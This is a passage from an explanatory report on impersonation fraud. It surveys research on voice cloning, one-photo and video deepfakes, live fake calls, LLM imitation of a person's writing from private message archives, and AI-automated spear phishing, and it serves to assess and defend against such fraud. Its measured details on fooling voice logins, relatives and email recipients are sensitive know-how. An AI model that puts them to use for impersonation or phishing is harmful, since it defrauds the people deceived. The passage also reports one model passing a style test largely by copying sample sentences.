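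People can recognize their partner's real voice from half a second of speech, and Barrington and colleagues found that AI voices were harder to spot in short clips. This suggests that a few cloned words could be enough for recognition while leaving little time to notice flaws, but nobody in these studies played a short clone to someone who knew the speaker. López-Jareño and colleagues found that listeners caught 71.1% of cloned Spanish interviews but only 51.4% of cloned Spanish audiobooks. Clones seem easier to detect when they have to sound spontaneous, which should help the recipient of a long conversation.

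Stress is the least tested of the three, because no ethics board would let researchers convince people that their daughter had been kidnapped. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tried a mild substitute. They showed 47 people pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip and asked them to mark any passages that sounded artificial. The pictures had no overall effect on accuracy, though people shown pleasant ones spent about half a minute less on each clip. Listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech whichever pictures they saw. Unpleasant pictures are much less stressful than hearing a daughter in tears, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to a faked emergency call.

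A German police case gives some idea of how fear can affect a listener. In July 2026, a supposed doctor told an 80-year-old woman on the Baltic coast that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident. She then heard from a woman posing as her daughter. The voice was so similar that she at first believed it was her daughter, and she went to fetch money. As Notebookcheck points out, nobody knows whether the callers used a clone. A stranger with a roughly similar voice may have been enough to fool her.

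Practice doesn't appear to help much. Players in Müller and Choong's game got immediate feedback on every answer, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, then stopped improving after about 20. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but not their judgments. Barrington and colleagues note that real recipients are likely to pay less attention to the voice than volunteers in an experiment.

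### Clones and voice-login systems

Some banks and government services identify people by voice. The software compares the caller's speech with a stored sample and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a cut-off. Clones that Alania-2 made from 20 to 30 seconds of speech scored well above the cut-off its developers used to tell speakers apart in tests, so a login that relied only on that software and cut-off would usually have accepted them. Commercial systems have their own software and settings, but CREST warns that clones can fool the kind used in banking and government.

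Software can accept a cloned voice that people would reject. *VIPBench* compared scores from eleven speech models with listeners' answers. When a clone scored high, listeners answered "same person" less often than the pattern for real recordings implied. *VIPBench* predicts that a typical bank system would accept clones that people would hear as somebody else, and suggests training the software on human judgments to catch some of them. That would not stop a clone good enough to convince both the software and listeners.

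Another defence is software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. If its mistakes fell evenly on real and fake speech, it would wrongly flag about one genuine caller in 18. Its accuracy dropped to 83.7% on systems that generate speech with a language model, the design used by VALL-E and many current open models. Such detectors also tend to do worse on voice generators that were not in their training data.

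## How many pictures or how much video does a moving likeness need?

Current software can turn a single photograph into a video in which the person appears to say anything the user chooses. The video usually shows the face from the front, with lips that match the words. Footage of the person adds other angles and shows how they move when they talk. A photograph reveals little about the voice, although in February 2026 a Chinese video generator seemed to reproduce a man's voice from his face.

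### Three methods

Face-swapping software replaces an actor's face in every frame of a video with the face of the person being copied, and keeps the actor's movements and expressions. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) used four such programs to help build a large collection of fake videos for testing detection software. It gave each program one picture of the new face and a video of somebody else, and matched the two people by language and, where possible, by sex, age group and ethnicity. Because the software changes only the face, an impostor likewise needs an actor of roughly the right age and build, and has to clone the person's voice separately.

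Photo animation starts from a still picture and generates every frame of the video. A speech recording determines the mouth movements, and the model adds blinks, nods and expressions that plausibly fit the speech. Some systems take the movements from a video of another person instead.

Video-reference systems use a clip of the person to generate new footage that imitates their behavior as well as their looks. A simpler technique, lip synchronization, redraws only the mouth in an existing video to match new speech, so it requires footage that already shows the person in a suitable setting.

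### What a single photograph can produce

Animating a photograph used to take much longer than the resulting video lasted. In *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that leading systems need several minutes to generate five seconds of video. Their own system, developed at Microsoft, generates 42 frames a second on one data-center chip, faster than the roughly 25 frames a second of ordinary video. The seven earlier systems in their comparison generated between 0.27 and 13.3 frames a second.

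The photograph accounts for much of this speed. Video models work on a compressed version of the video and expand it into frames at the end. Because a talking portrait shows the same person throughout, the Microsoft system takes the person's appearance from the photograph during that last step. The compressed version needs to contain little more than movement, so it can be 10 to 15 times more compact than in common video models.

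Xu and colleagues measured lip synchronization with software that compares mouth movements with the sound and gives a confidence score. With one picture, their system scored 8.94 on a set of short test clips, compared with 8.80 for the best earlier system. Adding more pictures made almost no difference: it scored 9.06 with two and 9.00 with three.

Extra pictures did improve the overall look of the video. The statistical distance between the generated clips and real footage fell from 62 with one picture to 49 with two and 43 with three. However, the extra pictures were frames from the same recordings used as the real footage, so a snapshot from another day would probably help less.

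The system learned how faces move from 330 hours of video of about 10,000 people. As with voice cloning, most of the data comes from people other than the one being impersonated.

### What a video of the person adds

A photograph shows someone from one angle, in one light and with one expression, and a model has to make up everything else. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper by the AI video company HeyGen, gives this as a reason why animated photographs lose their resemblance to the person. HeyGen's system instead uses a video of the person, so the model can pick up fixed features such as the teeth, wrinkles and face shape. It can also pick up the rhythm of the person's speech, how wide their mouth opens, and their characteristic smiles, small expressions and gestures.

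The developers trained the model on pairs of clips showing the same person in visibly different scenes. Because the model could not succeed by copying the background, it had to learn what stays the same about a person.

The reference video can last from a few seconds to several minutes. The developers say a short clip shows the model the person's basic appearance, and a longer one lets it reproduce how the person talks. The system's voice cloning needs as little as ten seconds of sound, which can come from the same clip.

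HeyGen compared its system, Avatar V, with four rivals, using a face-recognition score that works like the speaker similarity score for voices. Real footage scored 0.861, Avatar V 0.840, and the rivals between 0.714 and 0.838. The score is a poor guide to how people judge likeness, because HeyGen's own trained raters gave the rival with 0.838 the lowest mark for likeness, 4.18 out of 5, and gave Avatar V 4.98. The lip-synchronization score is a poor guide too, since Avatar V scored 8.97 and the real recordings only 7.93.

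It is harder to tell how much of the quality comes from the video. One rival that animates a single picture scored 0.732 on face recognition and 3.59 out of 5 for natural movement, while Avatar V scored 0.840 and 4.48. This fits HeyGen's argument, but the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would give one model a photograph, then ten seconds of video, then ten minutes, much as Chen and colleagues did with recordings of speech. HeyGen does not report such a test, so it is unknown how much data a model needs to copy somebody's mannerisms on video.

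### How many viewers accept the result

HeyGen also showed three raters 18 pairs of videos, each with one real recording and one fake of the same person, and asked which was real. They chose correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 11 of the 18 fakes fooled at least one rater. Someone who receives a video call has no real version next to it, so the 77.8% may overstate how often recipients would notice a fake.

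Segna and colleagues asked 51 people to rate 1,036 clips, one at a time, as real, probably real, probably fake or fake. The raters were fluent in the languages spoken.

| Type of clip | Material showing the person copied | Share of clips rated real or probably real |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine webcam recording | – | 88% |
| Face swap, four programs | One picture | 37–50% |
| Animated photograph, four programs | One picture | 11–48% |
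| New lip movements, three programs | An existing video | 38–44% |

The best programs in each group therefore fooled viewers almost half the time. The ranges are rough because viewers rated as few as 18 clips from some face-swapping programs. The fakes that fooled people most often were not always the hardest for software to detect.

Cloned speech seems to have given many fakes away. For two of the lip-synchronization programs, viewers accepted as real 63% and 67% of the clips that used the person's real speech, but only 38% and 27% of those that used a cloned voice. Only about 30 clips per program used real speech. Cloned speech may also have made the picture worse, because detectors that looked only at the images found those clips easier to spot. Face swaps had an advantage because they kept the actor's natural voice, but that would not help an impostor whose recipient knows the real person's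 voice.

These viewers were judging strangers. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), people did worst on deepfakes of faces they recognized, correctly identifying only 23% as fake. Across real and fake clips combined, however, they were slightly more accurate with familiar faces than with less familiar ones (79% against 76%). Together, these results suggest that they tended to accept a face they knew as genuine.

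But the faces were mostly celebrities', and the researchers point out that the generators may have learned from more footage of famous people and so produced better fakes of them. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) notes that liking or sympathizing with the person shown also affects such judgments. As with voices, an experiment with parents, partners and close colleagues is still missing.

### Keeping it up in a live call

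A live call is harder to fake than a recorded clip because the likeness has to respond to another person for as long as that person wants to talk. Even so, fraudsters have already staged a fake video meeting, as an employee of the engineering company Arup discovered in 2024.

Delay is the most obvious problem. *Hallo-Live* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to 0.94 seconds, about a hundredth of the delay of the model it started from. It generates a face and its speech together at about 20 frames a second on two data-center chips. It works from written prompts, so the result is evidence about speed, not about likeness to a particular person.

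Some delay is difficult to avoid, because a speaker's lips often begin to form a sound before anyone can hear it. A model that receives only present and past sound therefore draws the lips late. Li and colleagues' system generates a little of the upcoming speech in advance to prevent this, which adds delay. Speeding up a model also tends to remove fine detail from the face, flatten the speech and put picture and sound out of sync. The researchers had to change the training to limit these problems.

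A delay of nearly a second would be most noticeable when someone interrupts. The animated face would keep talking for a moment before reacting, and the impostor would also need time to produce a reply. Face swapping avoids the first delay because the actor hears the interruption and reacts naturally. Segna and colleagues included one face-swapping program made for live use. Viewers accepted 42% of its clips, but they rated only 19, and all were recordings.

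Side views are another weakness. *AudioLift* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built a complete three-dimensional talking head from one portrait and a speech recording. Seen from the front, it scored 0.666 for face recognition against the original portrait, well below the scores in HeyGen's comparison, though the test footage was different. The researchers also compared their heads with real people filmed by many cameras at once. On a standard measure of image similarity, where higher is better, the heads scored 18.6 decibels from the front and 12.3 from new angles. Older methods did worse, producing heads that came away from the neck or turned blurry at the back.

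Jiang and colleagues trained the system to complete the back of the head in a way that is "plausible, rather than subject-exact". That is enough to convince a stranger, but a colleague who sees the real person every day might notice that the nose or jaw has the wrong profile if the caller turned far enough.

HeyGen's developers found that generating video in fewer steps, which saves time, made hands unstable and blurred the teeth. They adjusted the process to reduce both problems, but a live call leaves less time for such corrections. A face swap keeps the actor's real hands, but it becomes harder when a hand passes in front of the face, because the software must work out which parts of the image to replace.

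Errors can also build up over a long exchange. Avatar V generates video in sections of about 6.4 seconds, starting each one from the last frames of the previous one. It keeps using the first section as a reference so that the face doesn't gradually change. Xu and colleagues tested their system on one-minute clips, which are much shorter than a business meeting usually is, and one rival system could not handle even that length. Their own results were further from real footage than on the short clips, with a distance of 92 instead of 62, but the one-minute clips showed different people, so length may explain only part of the difference.

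### Guessing a voice from a face

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, began testing Seedance 2.0, a video generator that produces pictures and sound together. Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese video channel MediaStorm, uploaded a picture of his face. CGTN (2026) reported that he told viewers he had supplied no text or recording and that "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face". According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

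A person's face doesn't show what their office looks like. Pan concluded that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026). If so, the model had linked his face to footage in its training data, and the voice came from recordings he had published himself. For a person with no videos online, the model would probably have produced a voice that merely suited the face. The claim that the voice was close rests on Pan's own hearing, since none of these accounts includes a similarity score.

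ByteDance restricted the model within three days. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) describes the change as the withdrawal of one feature, but the operators also said that realistic photographs or videos of people could not be used as references. ByteDance's apps also began to require people to record their own face and voice before making an avatar of themselves, which is a form of consent check.

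In *Vclip*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the phone maker OPPO measured how close a voice guessed from a face comes to the real one. They trained a model on online videos to judge which voices go with which faces, and it rated a correct pair above a wrong one about 90% of the time. Much of its accuracy probably comes from sex, age and weight, which affect both appearance and voice. The researchers then generated 5,000 artificial voices, used the model to pick the ten that best suited each face, and compared those with the person's real voice.

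The average speaker similarity score was 0.254, compared with 0.131 for voices picked without regard to the face and 0.588 for clones that the same speech system made from real recordings. Using the picture therefore moved the score about a quarter of the way from that of a random voice to that of an ordinary clone.

Yet the chosen voices suited the faces as well as the real voices did, according to a second model that the researchers trained to assess the match. They argue that a face doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a voice, and that many voices can suit one face equally well. *Face2VoiceSync* (2025) also treats each face as compatible with a range of voices. A guessed voice might convince someone who has only seen a photograph of the person, but it is unlikely to convince a relative.

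### Someone with one public picture

Suppose the hospital porter's only trace online is a portrait on a staff page. An impostor could make the portrait speak or put the porter's face on an actor, but the voice, profile, teeth and laugh would all be guesses. A letting agent who has never met the porter couldn't tell that the guesses were wrong, but the porter's father could, and he would probably notice the voice first.

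Taking down the porter's other photographs would do little as long as one good portrait remained, because one is enough for a moving likeness seen from the front. Removing recordings of his voice and movements would help more. The wedding video matters most, because an impostor phoning his father would need only his voice.

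## How much of someone's writing does a convincing imitation need?

A language model needs only a few samples of someone's writing to pick up obvious habits, such as short sentences or frequent exclamation marks, but that is rarely enough to pass for the person. In the largest experiment with people who knew the writer, a model trained on thousands of private messages passed in 44% of short text chats, while the real person passed in 71%.

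### Style and knowledge

A voice clone reproduces how a person sounds, but the impostor still has to provide the words. A written message has only the words, so they must both sound like the person and fit what the person knows.

Almost any text, whatever its topic, shows some of its author's style, such as their punctuation, favorite phrases, message length and use of emojis. The author's knowledge, which includes what they have done, whom they know and what they think, appears only in messages that mention it. A hundred product reviews may never reveal that their author has a sister. Writing samples that show style are likeness data, and facts about the person are context data.

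In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of friends tried to recognize each other in anonymous text chats. Afterwards they said they had relied on writing habits, personality and biographical facts.

Fine-tuning a language model on someone's messages mainly conveys their style, while retrieval mainly conveys knowledge. In retrieval, software searches an archive for old messages relevant to the current conversation and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model itself. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Asked about favorite films, the fine-tuned model answered briefly and in the right tone that it liked mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, which was in the archive, but sounded less like the volunteer.

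Across 60 questions, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval helped most with personal opinions. A model that used both did best. People who knew the volunteer ranked its answers above those from fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons, and above those from retrieval alone in 69%.

### Imitation from a handful of samples

An impostor without such an archive might use few-shot prompting instead. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the writing of 400 ordinary authors. The researchers gave a model a neutral summary of each original text and five other samples by the same author, then asked it to write the text in that author's style. They used software trained to verify authorship to judge whether the imitation and the original came from the same person. For comparison, they repeated the test with only the summary.

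| Type of writing | Accepted as the same author, no samples | Accepted as the same author, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The ranges cover the four models that Wang and colleagues tested both with and without samples of the author's writing. For news and email, the software accepted most imitations even when the model had seen nothing by the author. Each imitation covered the same events as the original, and that overlap probably accounts for much of the score. The samples added between 1 and 13 percentage points. In a smaller follow-up test, giving the model ten samples instead of two made very little difference.

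*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports a much less alarming result for emails, even though both teams used messages from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The study also tested text messages and tweets. OpenAI's GPT-4o had to rewrite a passage by somebody else in each target's style, so its imitations could not benefit from shared subject matter. Six verification methods, some of them developed for forensic work, mostly rejected these imitations. They were least confident in rejecting emails and most confident in rejecting tweets. More elaborate instructions to the model did not consistently work better than a single sentence.

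GPT-4o's imitations were detectable partly because their writing was too varied. They used a wider range of words than the people they copied, and they shrank less when Zeng and Nini compressed the files, a sign that they reused phrases less often than real people do. Two of the six methods were better at rejecting the AI's imitations than at telling real people apart.

### A same-author test and its threshold

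Both of those experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models current in January 2026, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. Each model received three product reviews by one person, totaling about 2,100 words, and wrote a new review of a different type of product.

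To decide whether an imitation had succeeded, the researchers used LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to convert a text into a list of numbers representing its author's style. The distance between two texts is

distance = 1 − similarity

where the similarity is calculated in the same way as the speaker similarity score for voices. A distance of 0 means that the program sees no difference in style.

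To set a cut-off, the researchers measured distances between pairs of genuine reviews by 2,144 people. The distance averaged 0.197 for pairs by the same person and 0.371 for pairs by different people, and the value that best separated the two groups was 0.2648. An imitation passed if its distance from the reviews that the model had seen was below that value. If one picks a same-author pair and a different-author pair at random, the same-author pair is closer about 96% of the time.

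Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. The other three models never passed. Apart from Gemini and Claude, the models' reviews were on average more than 0.43 away from the target's own, further than the typical distance between two strangers.

Gemini owed much of its success to copying. Around 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched a sentence in the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Two sets of genuine reviews by the same authors had 58 such matches. Gemini copied nearly as much when told not to. The other models reused less of the samples' phrasing than the authors did from one review to the next, which fits Zeng and Nini's finding about repetition.

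Copying a person's sentences is cheating in a test of whether a model can learn their style, but it may help an impostor, because recipients expect to see a sign-off that the real person always uses. The copied sentences must suit the new message, however, and a stock phrase about being happy with a purchase is easier to reuse than most things people write to their families.

Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 authors whose reviews were most alike, which made the task easier. Even within that group, all the models tended to do better with authors who wrote more consistently, although the effect was not statistically significant for one model. An unusual style made no reliable difference. A manager who signs off every email the same way may therefore be easier to imitate than a more eccentric colleague whose messages vary.

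*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) also used LUAR, this time to score an open-weight model's imitations of 50 bloggers. On a scale where higher means more alike, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. Imitations based on five posts scored 0.508 against the real blogger's writing. Without any information about the blogger, the model's text scored 0.484, so the five posts closed less than a tenth of the gap between that score and the blogger's own.

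Sawant found that LUAR could usually match imitations of the same blogger, so the samples did affect how the model wrote. But all the imitations remained much more like each other than like anything a human had written. Sawant concludes that closing this gap probably requires training the model on the author's writing.

### What training on the author adds

Studies of literary imitation support that conclusion. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with graduate training in creative writing and three AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete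 works, the experts chose the AI passage as the more faithful one in an estimated 74% of comparisons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which also compared trained writers with AI, found the same reversal in experts' overall preference.

Fine-tuning also removed most signs of AI. A leading detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The median cost was $81 per author, and authors with longer collected works were no easier to imitate. However, the readers compared the AI with another imitator, not with the author. Every author had also published at least a book's worth of polished prose, which few victims of fraud have done, since a private person's writing consists mostly of messages.

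### Chats with people who know the writer

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages. They recruited 114 friends, relatives and acquaintances of these people, who each had a series of three-minute text chats and judged after each one whether they had been talking to the person they knew or to an AI. The pass rate is the share of chats judged to be with the person.

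Each training example was one reply the person had sent, plus the conversation before it. The replies averaged about 15 words, so 500 examples contain only about 8,000 words written by the person. The word counts in the table are rough conversions from the study's own units.

| Who or what was chatting | The person's own words used for training | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three large models, not fine-tuned, with retrieval | none | 5%, 12.5% and 25% |
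| Small model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with retrieval | about 8,000 | 25% |
| Same model, 4,000 examples, with retrieval | about 55,000 | 35% |
| Same model, full history of about 13,000 examples | about 190,000 | 42% |
| Same model, full history, with retrieval | about 190,000 | 44% |
| The real person | – | 71% |

The pass rate rose by ten points when the number of examples grew eightfold, from 500 to 4,000, and by another nine when it then roughly tripled. Unlike the gains from longer voice clips, these show no sign of leveling off within the range tested. The margins of error are around nine points either way, so the true gains may be larger or smaller than measured.

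The large models that were not fine-tuned had more data than the table might suggest, since they were given a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages and could also use memories that software had extracted from the whole archive. Participants still easily recognized them as imitations, often because their messages were too enthusiastic. A much smaller model fine-tuned on 500 examples did as well as the best of them.

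Shi and colleagues found the same division between style and knowledge as Guo and colleagues. Some chats began with a general topic that required little personal information, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favorite vacation. Adding retrieval to the fully trained model raised its average rating on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On general topics, the rating fell from 3.5 to 3.2, partly because the model inserted retrieved details where they didn't belong.

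Even close friends and siblings could be fooled if they seldom exchanged messages with the person. The only personal characteristics that significantly predicted whether participants guessed correctly were how often they texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. In one chat, the model wrote that it had once bought an expensive camera. The participant could not remember the person ever being interested in photography, but the tone was right, so they decided it was the person.

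Questions about the present worked better than questions about the past. Participants who asked about a recent football game or where the person was at that moment consistently exposed the AI, whereas asking "Are you AI?" did not. A model connected to the internet could now look up the game, but it would still have to guess what the person was doing unless the impostor had found out.

Participants knew that some of their partners would be AI, and they judged their real friends to be human in only 71% of chats. Even a perfect imitation would probably pass only about as often, so the imitations' 44% pass rate is closer to success than it appears. The participants were mostly computer science students in their twenties, who may be harder to fool than other people.

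### Strangers and friends

Guo and colleagues had seven friends of a volunteer, and five strangers who had read a short profile, each rank six answers to the same question by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. One answer was real, and the others came from versions of a small open-weight model. The strangers ranked answers from one of the AI versions first more often than the volunteer's own. The friends ranked the real answers first most often, significantly ahead of the best AI version.

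The result comes from one volunteer and 12 judges, but its direction makes sense. The strangers could only judge whether an answer suited someone with that education and job, and language models are good at producing plausible answers. The friends could compare each answer with years of conversation. They also had the real answer in front of them, unlike the recipient of a fraudulent message.

The researchers also gave their best model progressively longer histories, from the most recent year to all ten. Its answers overlapped more with the volunteer's real ones as the history grew to about eight years, but not beyond that, possibly because people's habits and opinions change. The measure was automatic, so it isn't clear whether the friends would have noticed the improvement.

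Wellyanto and colleagues made the comparison harder by hiding from the judges that an AI was taking part. Their system imitated the lead author, who supplied 434,085 messages from a decade of conversations (about 39% written by him), a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. They did not fine-tune the model. For each reply, they gave it the 50 most relevant passages from the archive along with the other material.

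Twenty friends who had known the author for at least two years took part. In one round, each judge chatted with two players, one of whom was supposedly the author, but the players were actually the AI and a mutual friend pretending to be him. Judges picked the AI as the author in 7 of 10 games. In another round, the AI played against the author himself, and judges picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI imitates him better than a friend does, or that judges can tell the AI from the author.

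The judges had less evidence than a suspicious relative would have. They had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions that would have immediately revealed who was writing. When groups of three friends played the same game without any AI, they identified the right person in only 17 of 30 games. People may simply be bad at recognizing each other from a few dozen typed messages.

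When asked afterwards, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. Several found the imitation exaggerated, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. Another noticed that the player had ignored an insult the real author would have responded to. One judge recognized the author from a mention of New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The AI was in the same chat and missed the reference, even though it had ten years of messages to search.

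### Why software and readers disagree

Authorship software and human readers rely on different evidence. Software can measure how often someone uses small words such as "of" and "but", or how much they repeat themselves, which few readers notice. It usually can't tell whether a statement is true, but a friend may know that the writer has never been to New York.

Readers who look for conspicuous habits can also prefer an imitation to the person's own writing. Sawant had an AI judge read each blogger's posts, list five distinctive traits and check new texts for them. Imitations written from a description of the blogger's style showed 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the blogger's own posts. A model told that someone is known for exclamation marks might use them in every message, even though the person doesn't. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to LUAR's.

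Whether an imitation is convincing also depends on the reader. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts clearly rejected imitations by models that had not been fine-tuned, but college-educated general readers saw no difference in stylistic fidelity between those imitations and human ones. Recipients of fraudulent messages are more like the general readers.

Criminals deceived people by imitating someone else's writing long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later showed that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

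In fraud, the recipient's judgment matters first, because the money is usually gone before anyone analyzes the message. Verification software can help investigators afterwards, and a company could also run it on incoming mail, but many fraudulent messages, such as a two-line request to pay an invoice, would be too short for it. In Sawant's tests, LUAR picked out the same-author pair 76% of the time when it compared single blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, and 96% of the time with sets of five posts.

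Gupta and Ishihara similarly point out that a model that fails their test may still write well enough to mislead someone who isn't looking closely at style. The low pass rates in the software tests are therefore weak evidence of how many people an imitation would fool. The chats with friends are better evidence, but those friends were looking for an impostor, unlike most people who read a message from a familiar name.

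### How text differs from voice

A few seconds of speech are enough to copy a person's timbre because it is present in every syllable. Copying writing style takes a larger sample because most of the words in an email are ones anybody would use, and the habits that distinguish one writer from another show up only over many messages. This is why five samples, or three reviews, give a weak imitation, while the results in *IMPersona* were still improving at around 190,000 words.

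The kind of writing matters as well as the amount. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and Ishihara tested whether a model can learn from one kind of text and imitate the same person in another. The chief executive's forty hours of interviews would yield hundreds of thousands of words, but they show how she talks to journalists, not how she writes to the accounts department. Her own emails would be the best source for that, but they are not public. Fooling the clerk may not take a close imitation, though. If the two rarely write to each other, the clerk is like the friends in *IMPersona* who seldom texted. A brief, correctly spelled email signed with her name might be enough, and the difficult part would be knowing which payment to mention. A model can use facts like that equally well in a phishing email that imitates nobody's style.

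The porter and his father may text each other every day, so the father would be harder to fool in writing. To imitate the porter well, an impostor would need his private messages. The porter has published none of them, but each conversation is also on the other person's phone. The archive in *Who are you?* contained messages exchanged with 2,949 people. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the other people in those conversations receive no notice and cannot opt out.

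Stealing the porter's message archive gives a thief more than copying a clip from a public profile. The messages show how the porter writes to his father and mention his relatives, plans and debts. If the thief got them by breaking into the porter's account, the thief could also message his father from the porter's own address.

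## How much does personal information about the target add?

A few accurate facts about the recipient can nearly double the chance that a fraudulent email works, and sending it in a friend's name can raise that chance much further. More facts add little, and wrong ones make people suspicious. AI has mainly made the facts cheaper to find. In some experiments, it did for a few cents per person what had taken about half an hour of work.

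An impostor with a perfect copy of the hospital porter's voice still needs his father's phone number and a plausible story. The impostor can make up the story, since almost anyone can have a car accident, but has to know who the porter's father is, because the voice works only on someone who recognizes it.

The best measurements come from experiments on phishing, where fraudsters send messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. Researchers can vary what an email says about the recipient without copying anybody's voice or face, so they can measure the effect of context data separately. However, clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money, and none of these experiments combined personal facts with a cloned voice.

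### A friend's name

*Social Phishing* describes a 2005 experiment that tested whether knowing who someone's friends are makes phishing more effective. Researchers at Indiana University collected friendships from public social network pages, then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that seemed to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address. Both emails linked to a page outside the university's website that asked for the student's university password. In the group whose email seemed to come from a friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the control group.

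This experiment comes closest to targeted impersonation, because the apparent sender was a real person the recipient knew. The researchers did not try to imitate the friend's writing, so the friend's identity alone probably explains most of the difference. The gap might be smaller today because email systems block more forged addresses, and it may have been larger in this study because the researchers picked students who published a lot about themselves. Many of the students didn't realize that strangers could look up their friends online, so they believed afterwards that the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

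### Facts about the recipient

Later experiments mostly used invented senders and varied what the email showed about the recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. In one group, software searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email without human help, and 54% clicked the link. When a person could correct the software's work before the email was sent, 56% clicked. Of those sent an adapted spam email, 12% clicked.

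Emails by human experts also got 54%, although the experts researched no one individually and sent the same message about research assistant jobs to their whole group of about 25 people. Knowing that the recipients were students or researchers was enough to match the result of the software's individual research. But with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of the German university TU Braunschweig, as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each employee's email address and found information about 4,010 of them, or 51.8%. For most of these people, it then summarized the results in a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote an email, often an invitation to a conference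 or a collaboration. Other employees received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by AI or a password warning written by people.

The researchers divided the people with public information into three equal groups by the length of their profiles. The table gives the share of delivered emails in which the recipient clicked the link. It combines the two generic emails, which had similar results.

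| Public information found about the recipient | Email tailored by AI | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| None | – | 3.6% |

In Czybik and colleagues' study, tailoring emails raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among people with public information online. The researchers report that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate overall, but most recipients of their generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less. The 1.8 figure is the fairer comparison because the researchers chose at random which people with public information would receive a generic email. Some of that gain may come from the topic, since an invitation is more appealing than a survey or a password warning.

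More information did not make the emails work better. The people with the longest profiles clicked on tailored emails half as often as people in the other two groups, and hardly more often than on generic ones. The researchers attribute this to the software paraphrasing long profiles and losing the concrete details. But the differences they measured are small. A typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with the longest profiles and 18% in the other two. The researchers also suggest that people with a large public presence may be more careful with email, although these people clicked on generic emails about as often as the other groups did.

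A researcher with phishing expertise wrote emails to another 100 employees by hand, spending five minutes before each one on the same kind of web pages that the software had used. About 24% of recipients clicked, more than twice the software's rate. How the writer used the information therefore mattered more than how much there was. The software ran on small open-weight models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a trial with a few volunteers, so current models would probably narrow the difference somewhat.

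The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. The researchers exempted their own server from the spam filter so the emails would arrive. When they tried the filter on 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one.

### Details that help and details that hurt

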